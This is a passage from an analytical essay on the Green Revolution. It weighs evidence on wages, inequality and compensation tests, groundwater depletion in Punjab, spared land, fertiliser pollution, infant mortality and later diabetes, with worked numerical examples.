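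Elsewhere the new varieties did create farm work. Between 1966 and 1975 in Laguna, a province of the Philippines, tractors halved the labour needed to prepare a hectare of rice land. But farmers spent more than twice as many days weeding, and total labour per hectare rose from 88 to 106 days, according to Hayami and Ruttan.

Hayami and Ruttan also argue that critics blamed the seeds for the effects of population growth. In South and Southeast Asia the farm workforce was growing by 1 to 2.5 percent a year and farmland by 1 percent or less. As more people look for work on each hectare, wages tend to fall and rents to rise, whichever seeds farmers plant. A labourer's wage could therefore fall after the new varieties arrived and still be higher than it would have been without them. They cite research showing that real wages rose in Punjab and other parts of north India where the new seeds had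 spread widely, but stagnated or fell in parts of India where few farmers had adopted them. That comparison is suggestive, though Punjab also had better irrigation to begin with.

Conclusions about inequality also vary with who did the research and how. Freebairn (1995), in *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, compared more than 300 research reports published between 1970 and 1989. Inequality had grown, according to about four in five of those that reached a conclusion on it. This conclusion was more common in work by Western authors, general essays and studies of several countries than in work by Asian authors and case studies of India or the Philippines.

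This pattern could arise without prejudice, because a case study usually covers a place where farmers grow the new crop, while an essay on several countries also covers the gap between those places and the rest. The majority of four in five doesn't settle the matter either, because counting reports gives a short essay as much weight as a year of household interviews. Many of the reports may also be right about inequality without contradicting Hazell and Ramasamy, since inequality can grow while the poor become better off.

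### Land and the places left out

Griffin and others feared above all that small farmers would lose their land. The anthropologist John Harriss found little sign of this in the North Arcot villages, where families were dividing their holdings among their heirs and the dominant caste was not accumulating more land. But Moscona found that land ownership became more unequal in the Indian districts where the new seeds had raised farm wages.

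The two findings are compatible. A few villages in one district cannot represent India, and land ownership can become more unequal without anyone being driven out, perhaps because successful farmers buy fields from people who leave. But Moscona's result limits what the wage figures can prove. Land that yields more is worth more, and the owner keeps that increase, so a labourer who earns a fifth more than before may still be less able to afford a field.

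Comparing large and small farmers within a village also misses the people whose land did not suit the new crops. Two of the most successful Mexican wheats, Kalyan Sona and Sonalika, spread across the irrigated plains of northern India but not in the south and centre. *Left Behind by the Green Revolution* (Saha, 2023), a review of Baranski's book on Borlaug's wheats, finds convincing the argument that scientists neglected farmers who relied on rain because they were searching for one variety to suit every region. Most of these farmers had small holdings. The Rockefeller Foundation later helped set up an institute in Hyderabad for dry-region crops.

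Gains also varied between villages, depending on their water supply. John Harriss reports in *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* that North Arcot villages with better irrigation could grow crops for more of the year, needed more labour and often paid higher wages. A landless family in a well-watered village could therefore gain more than a landowner in a dry one.

Huang (2021), in *Agricultural Productivity and Income Divergence*, extends the argument to whole countries. Huang estimates that 38 of 78 developing countries had gained from the Green Revolution by 2000 and 40 had lost. The average gain was 66 percent of a country's 1960 income per head, and the average loss 44 percent. The losers were countries whose land did not suit the new varieties. In countries with below-average adoption, net grain imports rose from 6 percent of consumption in 1965 to 27 percent in 2000. Huang argues that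 cheap foreign grain drew these countries out of farming and into mining and raw materials, where workers learned fewer useful skills than in factories. Families then had more children and kept them in school for less time.

The count of 40 losers is shaky. Huang predicts each country's adoption from its soil and climate, so the result does not simply reflect poor countries buying less seed. But any war or debt crisis that struck the same countries in the same decades could look like an effect of grain imports. Which countries count as winners or losers also depends on Huang's decision to measure each one against the average adoption rate, so that a country at the average has, by construction, neither gained nor lost through trade. The result also conflicts with Moscona's. Huang thinks that exporting grain helped countries to industrialise, while Moscona found that the most open countries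 lost income when their farms became more productive. Huang does establish that losses could occur far from any field of dwarf wheat, and village studies cannot detect such losses.

### When a bigger harvest lowers the price

Grain prices connect all these groups. Evenson and Gollin say that farmers gained only if their costs fell by more than prices did. This refers to the cost of growing a tonne of grain, since farmers usually spent more on each hectare.

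Suppose two neighbours each have one hectare. Both harvest two tonnes, spend 100 and sell at 100 a tonne, so each makes a profit of 100. One adopts a new variety, but the other cannot because no canal reaches that neighbour's field. So many farmers elsewhere adopt the variety that the price falls to 90 a tonne.

| | Harvest (tonnes) | Price per tonne | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either farmer, before | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
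| Adopter, after | 3 | 90 | 110 | 160 |
| Neighbour, after | 2 | 90 | 100 | 80 |

The adopter's cost per tonne has fallen from 50 to about 37, while the price has fallen by only 10. The neighbour, who changed nothing, has lost a fifth of the profit. This is how the Green Revolution could harm farmers who never took part in it, and Mantell reports that some of them did lose income.

The rule leaves out some farmers who gain. If the price fell to 80, the adopter's costs would have fallen by less than the price, but three tonnes would still bring a profit of 130. The adopter would be worse off than before only if the price fell below 70. If enough farmers adopt, the price can fall that far, and then even adopters would have been better off if nobody had received the seed. A milder version of this happened in North Arcot between the early 1970s and early 1980s, when rice prices barely kept up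 with inflation and fertiliser costs rose. Hazell and Ramasamy found little upward trend in what farmers there earned per hectare after paying their running costs, despite the higher yields.

Much of the benefit went to people who buy food. In the example, consumers save 40 on the four tonnes they already bought and gain perhaps another 5 from the extra tonne. The saving of 40 comes entirely out of farmers' receipts, 20 from each neighbour. An analyst who counts cheaper bread as a benefit but leaves out the farmers' lost revenue will therefore get a total that is too high.

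Cheap grain matters most to the poor because they spend so much of their money on food. In North Arcot, food made up 70 to 80 percent of household spending in 1983–84. Hazell (2003) reports that the share of rural Indians below the poverty line fell from 50–65 percent before the mid-1960s to about a third by 1993, and credits much of the fall to farm growth and cheaper food. Farm growth had causes besides new seeds, so the fall in poverty doesn't measure the effect of the Green Revolution alone.

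Farmers who eat some of their own crop are partly protected from falling prices. If the neighbour keeps one tonne for the family and sells the other, he loses 10 instead of 20. Hayami and Ruttan infer that small farmers, who eat a larger share of what they grow, lose proportionately less than large commercial farmers do. A poor farmer who buys more grain than he sells may gain from lower prices without adopting the new technology.

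### Could the winners pay the losers?

In the example, the adopter gains 60, the neighbour loses 20 and consumers gain 45. To call the new seed beneficial overall, someone must decide how to combine these numbers.

The least controversial rule is the *Pareto test*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change passes if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any large technology passes. The new seed fails because the neighbour loses 20, and it would still fail if a million other people gained. Failing means only that the test cannot rank the change, not that the change is bad.

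In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker requirement. A change passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do compensate them. The adopter could give the neighbour 20 and keep 40, so the new seed passes. Most cost-benefit analysis applies this test in practice, since a positive total means the gains are large enough to cover the losses.

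The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change shifts prices a lot, both the change and its reversal can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test. This can happen because the amount needed to compensate people fully depends on their incomes and on what money will buy, and the change alters both.

The simpler, moral objection is that compensation helps the losers only if they receive it. The adopter could have spared 20 but did not pay it, so the neighbour's children eat no better.

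Defenders of the test reply that governments should choose whatever makes the total largest and then help the losers through taxes and benefits. They add that losses should even out over many decisions, since someone who loses from a new seed may gain from a new road.

Both answers are plausible in a country that redistributes reliably and spreads its projects widely, but they are harder to defend for India in the 1960s. Harriss-White and Harriss recount that attempts to redistribute land had largely failed there because big landowners had the political influence to evade the laws. Government shops in the North Arcot villages did sell subsidised rice, and the state provided free meals and paid work. But this help went to poor people whether or not the Green Revolution had harmed them. None of it reached farmers in other countries, and no government could tax wheat growers in Punjab to compensate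 African farmers for a fall in the price of grain.

The losses did not even out from one policy to the next either, because the same shortage of water could exclude a family from one benefit after another. A farmer without irrigation had little use for the new wheat. Cheap electricity for pumps did not help a farmer who had no well, and a guaranteed wheat price did not help one who grew millet.

### Counting a poor person's money for more

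Another response is to apply *distributional weights* when adding up gains and losses, so that a unit of money counts for more when a poorer person gains or loses it.

If 100 people with an income of 500 gain 10 each, and 20 people with an income of 250 lose 40 each, the gains come to 1,000 and the losses to 800. The unweighted total is +200, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. If money is instead weighted in inverse proportion to income, each unit the poorer group loses counts double, because its income is half that of the richer group. The losses then become 1,600 and the total is −600.

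Weighting gains and losses by the inverse of income amounts to adding up percentages of income instead of money. The 100 winners each gain 2 percent of their income, for a total of 200 percentage points. The 20 losers each lose 16 percent, for a total of 320. The net loss is 120 points. At an income of 500, each point is worth 5, so the result is again −600.

That figure is not an amount of money anyone could collect. With weights of 1 for the poorer group and one half for the richer group, the total would be −300. The verdict would be the same, because only the ratio between the weights affects whether the total is positive or negative.

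Many analysts calculate a person's weight by dividing a reference income by that person's income and raising the result to a power. A power of zero gives everyone the same weight, and a power of one gives the inverse weights above. With a power of two, a unit lost by the poorer group counts four times as much as one gained by the richer group, and the total is −2,200. In this example, the total turns negative once the poorer group's money counts for more than 1.25 times the richer group's, which corresponds to a power of about 0.3.

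The main argument for weights is that money does more for people who have little of it. Someone with an income of 250 who loses 40 may have to skip meals or sell an ox, while someone with an income of 500 who gains 10 may hardly notice. Leaving the weights out is also a judgement, because it gives every unit the same weight, whoever gains or loses it.

Critics of weights answer that no measurement can establish which power is right, and that anyone can pick a power that produces the verdict they want. The analyst can reduce this danger by publishing the weight at which the verdict changes. Readers who think a poor person's money should count at least one and a half times as much as a richer person's can then see that they should reject the change in the example.

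A more practical objection is that weights can justify waste. If poorer people's gains count double, a scheme that costs richer people 10 and brings poorer people 6 would pass, because the 6 counts as 12. But if the government could tax the same 10 and give poorer people 9 in cash, the scheme would be a wasteful way to help them. The objection is strong where the government could actually make such a payment. Where the rich can block it, the scheme may be the only help available, and rejecting it in favour of a payment that would not be made repeats the mistake of relying on compensation that is never paid.

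Some people object that weights do not go far enough. With a weight of two, the losses in the example count as 1,600, so the total would become positive again if more than 160 people gained 10 each, even though the 20 losers would still lose almost a sixth of their income. People who believe that small comforts for many can never justify serious hardship for a few will want a limit on how much any person can lose. No choice of income weights can guarantee such a limit.

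Giving more weight to poorer people's gains and losses could strengthen the case for or against the Green Revolution, because it would increase the importance of both a poor millet grower's losses and a labourer's savings on rice. If gains in irrigated villages were about 30 percent for labourers and farmers alike, weights inversely proportional to income would count a labourer's gain of 280 rupees the same as a large farmer's gain of 830. The result would depend heavily on how many of the poorest households sold more grain than they bought, and how many bought more than they sold. Average incomes by farm size, such as those from North Arcot, do not include these numbers.

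## What did it do to water and land, and when did the damage become visible?

Economists credit the Green Revolution with large income gains, but their estimates don't subtract the value of the groundwater farmers used up. The clearest case of depletion is Punjab, the centre of India's wheat boom, which now also grows about a tenth of India's rice in a climate too dry for rice without irrigation.

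### From wheat country to rice country

In 1960–61, Punjab's farmers grew rice on 240,000 hectares. Sonker and Kallummal (2025), in *Trade and Sustainability Challenges in India*, say rice growing began there on land that canal irrigation had waterlogged, where a somewhat lower water table would have done no harm. The new short varieties made rice profitable on ordinary fields too. Rice covered 2 million hectares by 1990–91 and 3.17 million by 2022–23, partly replacing maize, pulses and oilseeds. Yields rose from 1.2 to 4.3 tonnes per hectare.

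A year of rice followed by wheat uses about 1,030 millimetres of water, counting only what evaporates or passes through the plants. Punjab's rainfall averaged about 490 millimetres a year between 2000 and 2014 (Kishore, Singh and colleagues, 2021, *Impact of Subsoil Water Preservation Act, 2009 on burgeoning trend of groundwater*). Canals and wells have to supply the rest. Farmers came to prefer wells because they deliver water whenever the crop needs it. The number of tube wells rose from 200,000 in 1970 to more than 1.5 million today, according to Undark's *The Downstream Effects of India’s Green Revolution*.

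Farmers could also be sure of selling their rice. *When the remedy is worse than the disease* (Kishore and Ringler, 2022) reports that in 2019–20 Punjab's farmers sold 92 percent of their rice and 72 percent of their wheat to the government at guaranteed prices. Farmers who grew maize or pulses instead ran a much greater risk that the price would fall before the harvest.

In 1997 a new state government made electricity free for all farmers. By one estimate, running a submersible pump, which sits deep in the well and pushes the water up, cost 165 to 200 rupees an hour. A farmer who had paid about 180,000 rupees to install one could now pump as much as the supply allowed at no further charge. Within two years the irrigated area had grown by 450,000 hectares, or 18 percent.

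Each farmer who pumps also lowers the water under the neighbours' land, so the neighbours drill deeper. The average tube well was 15 metres deep in 1969–70 and 39 metres deep in 2013. In 2020 the geoscience magazine Eos described a farmer, Gurjap Singh, who could not grow rice that year because his 30-metre well no longer reached the water.

Deeper water takes more energy to lift. NDTV's *Punjab's Farmers Dig Deeper As Groundwater Levels Keep Falling* quotes a scientist who says the state's water table has dropped from less than 8 metres below ground in 1998 to more than 21 metres. Raising the same amount of water now takes more than two and a half times as much energy as it did in 1998. Farmers get the power free, so the state pays for the extra energy. Punjab's yearly subsidy for farm electricity rose from 9 billion rupees in 1996–97 to 83 billion in 2020–21, not adjusted for inflation.

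### Forty years of measurements

Officials and scientists noticed the overuse early.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 53 of the 118 administrative blocks that officials assess are drawing more groundwater than nature replaces |
| 1986 | A committee under the economist S. S. Johl advises moving a fifth of the rice and wheat land to other crops |
| 1997 | Punjab makes farm electricity free |
| 2002 | A second Johl committee proposes moving a million hectares to crops that need less water; farmers switch about 250,000 |
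| 2009 | Satellite researchers report that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan have lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater |
| 2009 | A state law bans the early planting of rice |
| 2025 | An official assessment finds that Punjab draws 26.27 billion cubic metres a year, against 16.80 billion that it could draw sustainably |

Johl's first report came only about twenty years after the first Mexican seed. His committee accepted that farmers needed subsidised power, but said that the price of water should at least reflect its scarcity. Helping farmers to switch crops would have cost the central government 12.8 billion rupees, and the committee expected this to save about 70 billion in public spending on grain purchases. Sonker and Kallummal write that governments carried out none of the recommendations. "No one listened," Johl told Eos at the age of 93. Punjab's rice harvest was growing by 7 percent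 a year in the 1980s, so the warning did not match what people saw in the fields.

The two GRACE satellites began measuring small changes in gravity in 2002. A region that loses water has less mass, so it pulls on the satellites slightly less. This let researchers check the well readings and calculate the region's total water loss, 25 years after the 1984 count of over-exploited blocks.

The 2009 law forbids farmers to sow rice nurseries before 10 May or to transplant the seedlings before a date in June. In the hot, dry weeks before the monsoon, flooded fields lose a lot of water to evaporation. One forecast was that delaying planting would reduce the fall in the water table by 30 centimetres.

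Kishore and colleagues tested the law by comparing Punjab with a weighted average of four other states, 63 percent of it Uttar Pradesh, which represented Punjab without the law. Before the law, the water table in this average stayed within 27 centimetres of Punjab's. Afterwards Punjab's fell faster, opening a gap of 1 to 4.5 metres. They conclude that the law was ineffective.

The law did not stop the decline in groundwater. But the comparison is weak evidence of how much Punjab would have lost without the law, because farmers in the comparison group irrigated their rice for less than a quarter as many hours per hectare as farmers in Punjab. Another cause of Punjab's pumping, such as free power, could have hidden a modest saving. An earlier study cited by Kishore and colleagues compared the years before and after the law and found that it had helped.

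The law also worsened air pollution. Rice planted later is harvested later, which leaves farmers little time to clear the straw before sowing wheat, so more of them burn it. Kishore and Ringler cite an estimate that people in Punjab, Haryana and Delhi lost 14.9 million years of life over five years to illness, disability and early death from crop burning. Farmers also burned straw before 2009, so the law can have caused only part of this loss. In 2022 the state allowed farmers who sow rice directly in the field to start earlier, partly to reduce burning. Kishore and Ringler warn that this may bring back some of the evaporation the law was meant to prevent.

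### Good harvests from a shrinking aquifer

According to the 2025 assessment, Punjab takes 156 litres of groundwater for every 100 it could take sustainably. NDTV's summary reports that extraction exceeds recharge "by 156%", which would be far worse. The shortfall is 9.47 billion cubic metres a year. If rice accounts for all of it, each kilo of rice uses nearly 700 litres of groundwater that isn't replenished.

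Neither yields nor farmers' incomes show this loss of groundwater. Punjab's rice harvest is among the steadiest of any Indian state, largely because farmers can pump for longer when the rains are poor. A steady harvest may therefore coincide with an unusually large loss of groundwater. Official records also obscure how much farmers rely on wells. IRRI's *Experts warn unresolved hydrological challenges threatening Northwestern India’s agri future* (2026) describes a method from the 1970s that counts a field as canal-irrigated if it receives a single watering from a canal, even if wells supply all the others.

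Proper accounts would subtract the value of the lost water from the value of the rice. The water's value is hard to set because it depends on what later farmers could have grown with it and how much weight we give their harvests today.

Sonker and Kallummal, writing for the Centre for WTO Studies in New Delhi, call the situation serious but not alarming and see no imminent threat to rice and wheat cultivation. They point out that extraction fell from 172 percent of the sustainable amount in 2015 to 157 percent in 2024, and that a smaller share of blocks is over-exploited than in 2011.

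The share of over-exploited blocks fell over that period only because officials now divide the state into 153 blocks instead of 138. The number of over-exploited blocks rose from 110 to 115. The fall in extraction is better news, but the aquifer will keep losing water as long as extraction exceeds 100 percent. If extraction kept falling at the pace of the past ten years, it would take about 36 more years to reach 100 percent. By then Punjab would have lost another 170 billion cubic metres, more than the 109 billion that the satellite researchers reported in 2009 for three states.

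Sonker and Kallummal make a better argument that replacing rice with cotton or sugar cane would save no water, since cotton followed by wheat uses 1,065 millimetres a year and sugar cane uses 1,600. However, they leave out maize followed by wheat, the rotation that rice displaced.

They may well be right that the harvest is safe for now. A farmer can keep growing rice as long as the pump reaches water and somebody pays for the electricity. The Central Ground Water Board has warned that Punjab will exhaust its groundwater down to 300 metres by 2039. Kamal Vatta of Punjab Agricultural University told NDTV that the water would not run out everywhere at the same time. He expects farming to become steadily more expensive and more unequal, because small farmers may not be able to afford deeper wells.

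### Seeds or policy?

Research on the causes of the damage has focused on policy. In *The role of farm subsidies in changing India's water footprint*, Chatterjee, Lamba and Zaveri (2024) estimate that government rice purchases could account for at least half of the fall in Punjab's water table over 34 years. Kishore and Ringler put the figure at 63 percent for the past two decades.

Cheap power seems to affect pumping less than one might expect. In *Electricity Prices, Groundwater and Agriculture*, Badiani and Jessoe used changes in Indian states' electricity prices to estimate that a 10 percent lower price leads to about 1.8 percent more pumping. Extrapolated to free power, their estimate implies roughly 18 percent more. Reversing such an increase would still leave Punjab pumping over 130 percent of the sustainable amount. The extrapolation is rough because free power is a far bigger change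 than most of the price changes behind such estimates.

Neighbouring Haryana, which kept a flat charge for farm electricity, saw its water table fall by 0.86 metres less than Punjab's over a decade. But under a flat charge, an extra hour of pumping still adds nothing to a farmer's bill, so the difference between the two states does not measure how much water farmers would save if they paid for each unit of electricity.

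The shares of the damage due to policy and to the new rice can add up to more than 100 percent, so subtracting the policy share from 100 does not give the rice's share. Suppose a district overdraws 10 units of water a year with both the new rice and a guaranteed price, 2 with the rice alone, 1 with the guarantee alone, and 0 with neither. Removing the guarantee would cut the overdraft by 80 percent, and removing the rice would cut it by 90 percent. These figures add up to 170 percent because most of the overdraft requires both causes. Guaranteed purchases could therefore explain half or more of Punjab's loss even if most of it would not have happened without the new rice.

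Farmers in West Bengal also grow high-yielding rice, and the state accounts for about as large a share of India's rice as Punjab. Yet Kishore and colleagues report that West Bengal draws only 45 percent of its available groundwater and that none of its blocks is over-exploited. Its climate is wetter, and only about a quarter of its wells are electric. High-yielding rice does not have to empty an aquifer, but it did in Punjab, where the climate was dry and farmers had a guaranteed buyer and free pumping.

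### Does avoidable damage count?

A verdict on the whole Green Revolution package in Punjab has to include the lost water, even if better policy could have prevented much of the loss. Someone who claims only that the new seeds would have been beneficial under better policy can exclude the avoidable damage, but must also exclude the grain that farmers would not have grown under that policy. Johl's first plan, for example, would have reduced rice and wheat output by 8 million tonnes.

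Some of the water produced no extra grain, and that waste is hard to blame on the seeds. In a recent trial, farmers received cash for the electricity they saved, along with eight hours of daytime power. They cut their electricity use and hours of irrigation by between 7.5 and 30 percent without losing any rice yield, according to Kishore and Ringler. However, a pilot in Gujarat that also paid farmers to save electricity found no reduction.

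Judging the rest of the damage depends on how likely better policy ever was. Plans to move farmers out of rice fell far short in 1986, 2002 and 2013. Punjab withdrew free power in 2002, but by 2008–09 it was spending more on the subsidy than ever. In 2020 farmers rejected a national plan to replace cheap electricity with cash payments. The central government also needed Punjab's grain. In 2023–24 the state supplied a quarter of the rice and nearly half of the wheat that the government bought for its food programme, Undark reports.

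People in 1966 could have foreseen that a subsidy would be hard to withdraw once many voters relied on it, though nobody could have predicted these events in detail. If a government could prevent damage in theory but has strong reasons not to, that damage should count almost fully against introducing the technology there. It counts much less against introducing the same technology somewhere with more rain or a different electricity policy.

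### Land that farmers did not plough

Higher yields also had an ecological benefit, because the same harvest takes less land. In a lecture in 2000, Borlaug calculated that growing the 1999 cereal harvest at 1950 yields would have taken about 1.8 billion hectares instead of the 600 million used.

Economists' estimates are less than a fortieth of this figure. In 2013, Stevenson and colleagues estimated that 18 to 27 million hectares of land had been spared. Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues estimated 16 million hectares for 1961 to 2015, with a range of 12 to 21 million, in *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions* (2025).

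Most of the gap arises because Borlaug was answering a different question. His figure covers the whole world, including America and Europe, and all the causes of higher yields, including fertiliser. The economists removed only the gains from improved varieties in developing countries. Borlaug also assumed that the world would have grown the same harvest whatever it cost. In the economists' models, lower yields raise food prices. People then eat a little less, and farmers put more work and fertiliser into their existing land, so they clear far fewer new fields.

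The two economic estimates differ much less, and their ranges overlap. Stevenson and colleagues used Evenson and Gollin's older yield estimates for 11 crops and divided the world into 18 climate zones. Baldos and colleagues had data on 19 crops and divided the world into about 120,000 squares, each with a limit on how much land farmers could still plough. They ran their model with and without the improved varieties. Where farmers adopted them, cropland tended to expand because farming had become more profitable. Elsewhere, lower grain prices discouraged farmers from clearing land, and this effect was larger.

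Some of the spared land was tropical forest, which holds a great deal of carbon and many species. Baldos and colleagues estimate that the new varieties prevented emissions equivalent to 5.35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and saved 1,043 threatened plant and animal species from extinction. The species estimate is less certain, with a range of 616 to 1,503. It comes from a formula that relates the area of habitat to the number of species it can support, not from a count of surviving species.

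Both runs of the model use the world's actual population and incomes. If Gollin and colleagues are right, a world without the Green Revolution would have had many more people and much lower incomes. The larger population would have increased the need for farmland, but lower incomes would have reduced it because people would have eaten less meat. It is unclear which effect would have been larger.

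Comparisons between countries give conflicting results. Gollin and colleagues found that each one percent of predicted yield gain was associated with about 1.5 percent less harvested land. For the average country, with a predicted gain of 44 percent, this would mean over 40 percent less harvested land than without the new varieties, a much larger effect than in the economic models. Moscona found more land in farming where the new seeds raised productivity most, both across countries and across Indian districts.

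Trade may explain part of the disagreement, since farmers who can export their extra grain have a reason to plough more land, and the effects Moscona finds are stronger in places that traded more. The two studies also measure farmland differently. Gollin and colleagues count harvested area, so a field with two crops a year counts twice, while Moscona uses the share of land in farming.

Neither comparison can measure the change in total farmland worldwide. Suppose farmers in one district adopt the new seed and plough one more hectare. Grain prices fall, and farmers abandon one hectare in each of three other districts. The adopting district has gained two hectares relative to each of the others, yet total farmland has shrunk by two. Moscona's result is therefore compatible with a net saving of land. The models' range of roughly 12 to 27 million hectares saved seems the best available estimate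 for the world. That is between one and two percent of all cropland, far less than Borlaug suggested but still a large area of forest and grassland.

### Nitrogen

Farmers grew more food on almost the same amount of land partly by using much more fertiliser. *An assessment of the linkages between GM crop biotechnology and climate change* cites figures from the ecologist David Tilman showing that food production doubled in 35 years, while farmland grew by only 10 percent and nitrogen fertiliser use grew almost sevenfold. Punjab's farmers tripled their annual use, from 526,000 tonnes of nitrogen in 1980–81 to 1.57 million tonnes in 2021–22.

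Stone writes that only 17 percent of fertiliser ends up in food. Some of the rest stays in the soil or goes into straw and animal feed, but a lot of nitrogen washes into rivers and lakes, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, the water loses oxygen and fish suffocate. Nitrate also seeps into drinking water, where it can harm infants.

Some of the nitrogen escapes into the air as nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 273 times as powerful as carbon dioxide over a century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assumes by default that fields lose about one percent of the nitrogen in fertiliser this way. At that rate, emissions from 1.25 billion tonnes of nitrogen would cancel the entire carbon saving of 5.35 billion tonnes that Baldos and colleagues attribute to improved varieties. The world's farmers now spread that much nitrogen in a little over a decade. The new varieties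 are responsible for only part of this use, because rich countries use a good deal of fertiliser and farmers elsewhere would have used some on the old seeds too. But Baldos and colleagues count only the carbon from clearing land, so the net saving is smaller than their figure, and perhaps much smaller.

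## What did it do to people's health, from infancy to old age?

Whether the Green Revolution looks good or bad for health depends on the age of the people studied. More babies lived to their first birthday where the new seeds spread, but fertiliser that got into the water probably killed others. Indian men born in well-watered districts after the seeds arrived also seem to have more diabetes than they otherwise would. Nobody could have discovered this in the 1970s because those men were still children.

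### Surviving the first year

*Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) provides the widest evidence on survival. It covers about 600,000 children born in rural areas of 37 developing countries between 1961 and 2000. The data come from surveys in which women aged 15 to 49 list every child they have given birth to and report when any died.

Nobody had recorded which seeds farmers around each village were planting, so the researchers estimated how much of the cropland was under modern varieties. They combined maps of the crops in each square of land about ten kilometres wide with national figures for the share of each crop that was modern. For example, if wheat covers 60 percent of a village's cropland and millet 40 percent, and nationally half the wheat but only a tenth of the millet is modern, the estimate for the village is 34 percent. In northern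 Nigeria the estimate stayed low for decades because farmers grew mostly millet and breeders had no suitable varieties to offer until the 1980s.

The researchers then tested whether infant deaths fell faster than the national trend where modern varieties spread faster than the national trend. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed across a whole country at once, such as a vaccination campaign. An extra 17 percentage points of cropland under modern varieties was associated with infant mortality about 1.3 points lower.

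By 2000, modern varieties covered about 63 percent of the crop area in the developing world. Von der Goltz and colleagues estimate that this level of coverage reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, which would mean 3 to 6 million fewer infant deaths a year. In their sample, infant mortality was 18 percent in the early 1960s and 8 percent in the late 1990s. The estimated reduction is a projection, though. The average child in the sample was born where modern varieties covered only 13 to 18 percent of the crop area, to a mother who had never moved house.

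Several checks support the result. The researchers found no significant effect in towns, where few families farm. Good government might have led to both better seed and healthier babies, so they also replaced each country's adoption rates with those of its neighbours, and the effect did not shrink. A comparison of siblings gave a smaller and less certain effect.

The regional estimates are much rougher. Almost three quarters of the births were in Africa, where the new seeds spread least, and for sub-Saharan Africa alone the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate for South Asia is too large to be literally correct. It implies that going from no modern varieties to full coverage would cut infant mortality by 18 percentage points, which is more than India's entire rate of about 16 percent in 1960.

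India has better data, because officials there did record how much land each district planted with HYVs. *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India* (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2020) matched those records to births up to the late 1990s. An extra 21 percentage points of land under HYVs in the year of a child's birth lowered infant mortality by 0.50 percentage points, from an average of 9.8 percent. Von der Goltz and colleagues calculate that raising adoption from nothing to half the land would mean 15 fewer deaths per 1,000 births based on the Indian study, and 33 to 38 fewer based on their own.

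Before 1968, infant deaths were falling no faster in the Indian districts that later adopted the new crop varieties most widely than in other districts. Comparing children of the same mother also gives nearly the same result as comparing children across a district. But Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean natural experiment. If a state built roads and clinics in the districts where farmers were taking up the new wheat, those may have saved some of the babies.

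Both studies find that poorer families gained most. In the 37 countries, a ten-point rise in the use of modern seed lowered infant mortality by about 0.7 points for the children of most mothers and by 1.0 for the children of mothers who worked for wages on other people's farms. In India the gain was larger for low-caste children and for the children of less educated women. Griffin and other early critics had expected such households to miss out on the benefits of the new seeds.

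Girls gained less than boys in both studies. In India the effect for girls was about half as large as for boys, and across the 37 countries it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Newborn boys are frailer, so the same improvement in a mother's diet may save more of them. Parents may also have spent the extra income on their sons. Von der Goltz and colleagues found signs of a benefit for girls mainly in countries where girls' school enrolment was closer to boys'. This suggests discrimination, but the pattern is weak.

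In China, breeders had begun releasing improved varieties before the Green Revolution. *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality in China* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 65,362 rural births between 1954 and 1987. It compared counties whose land suited wheat and maize with counties whose land did not, as yields in breeders' trials rose. In counties where land suitability was one standard deviation above average, the rise in yields was associated with infant mortality about 0.14 percentage points lower, against an average of 6.3 percent. The association remained when the study excluded the famine of 1959–61. The estimate is small, partly because the method cannot detect a benefit that reached all counties equally. Von der Goltz and colleagues' method likewise misses any fall in food prices across a whole country.

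### Fertiliser in the water

Indian farmers spread fertiliser early in the growing season, so the amount that reaches rivers and wells varies over the year. Nitrogen in the water peaks in January in the northern wheat states, while phosphate peaks in September in the rice states of the south and east. Two babies conceived in the same month in different states can therefore begin life with quite different amounts of fertiliser in the local water.

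Brainerd and Menon (2014), in *Seasonal effects of water quality*, used this difference as an instrument. They scored the water in each state and month by how many of seven chemicals found in fertiliser exceeded American limits for drinking water. A 10 percent higher score in the month of conception raised infant mortality by 4.6 percent and deaths in the first month of life by 6.2 percent. These are percentages of the death rate, so infant mortality in their sample would rise from 7.4 percent to about 7.7 percent. The effect on newborns was more than twice as large for children of uneducated women as for those of educated women, who may have been more likely to filter or chlorinate their water.

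The size of this effect is doubtful. When Brainerd and Menon compared water and deaths directly, without using the planting seasons, the effect almost vanished. They blame poor measurement, which is plausible because a single score represented the water of a whole state. But sowing time also brings heat, hard work and disease, which could explain some of the effect. Allowing for weather and women's work changed the estimate little, but allowing for malaria and tuberculosis cut it by about half. Fertiliser in the six months before conception, which should not have mattered, showed an effect of similar size, although it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study is reasonable evidence that fertiliser in the water kills some babies, but its estimate of how many is unreliable.

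Pesticides are harder to study in this way because farmers spray when pests appear, not at a fixed time of year. John and Babu (2021), in *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*, describe Indian farmers who spray without masks or gloves, and they warn of damage to the nerves, hormones and immune system. They do not estimate how many people have fallen ill.

### Diabetes forty years later

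HYVs need water at the right moment, so Indian farmers adopted them faster where they could pump groundwater. After 1966, the share of farmland under HYVs rose by about 8 percentage points more in groundwater-rich districts than in others. *The Curse of Plenty* (Sekhri and Shastry 2024) compares men born from 1951 to 1965 with men born from 1966 to 1981 in both kinds of district. If diabetes increased more from the older group to the younger one in groundwater-rich districts, the paper attributes the extra increase to the new crops.

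In a survey of about 35,000 men in 2004–05, men born in groundwater-rich districts after the seeds arrived were 2.0 percentage points more likely to have diabetes than expected from the comparison. When Sekhri and Shastry compared districts only within the same state, the difference was 3.9 points.

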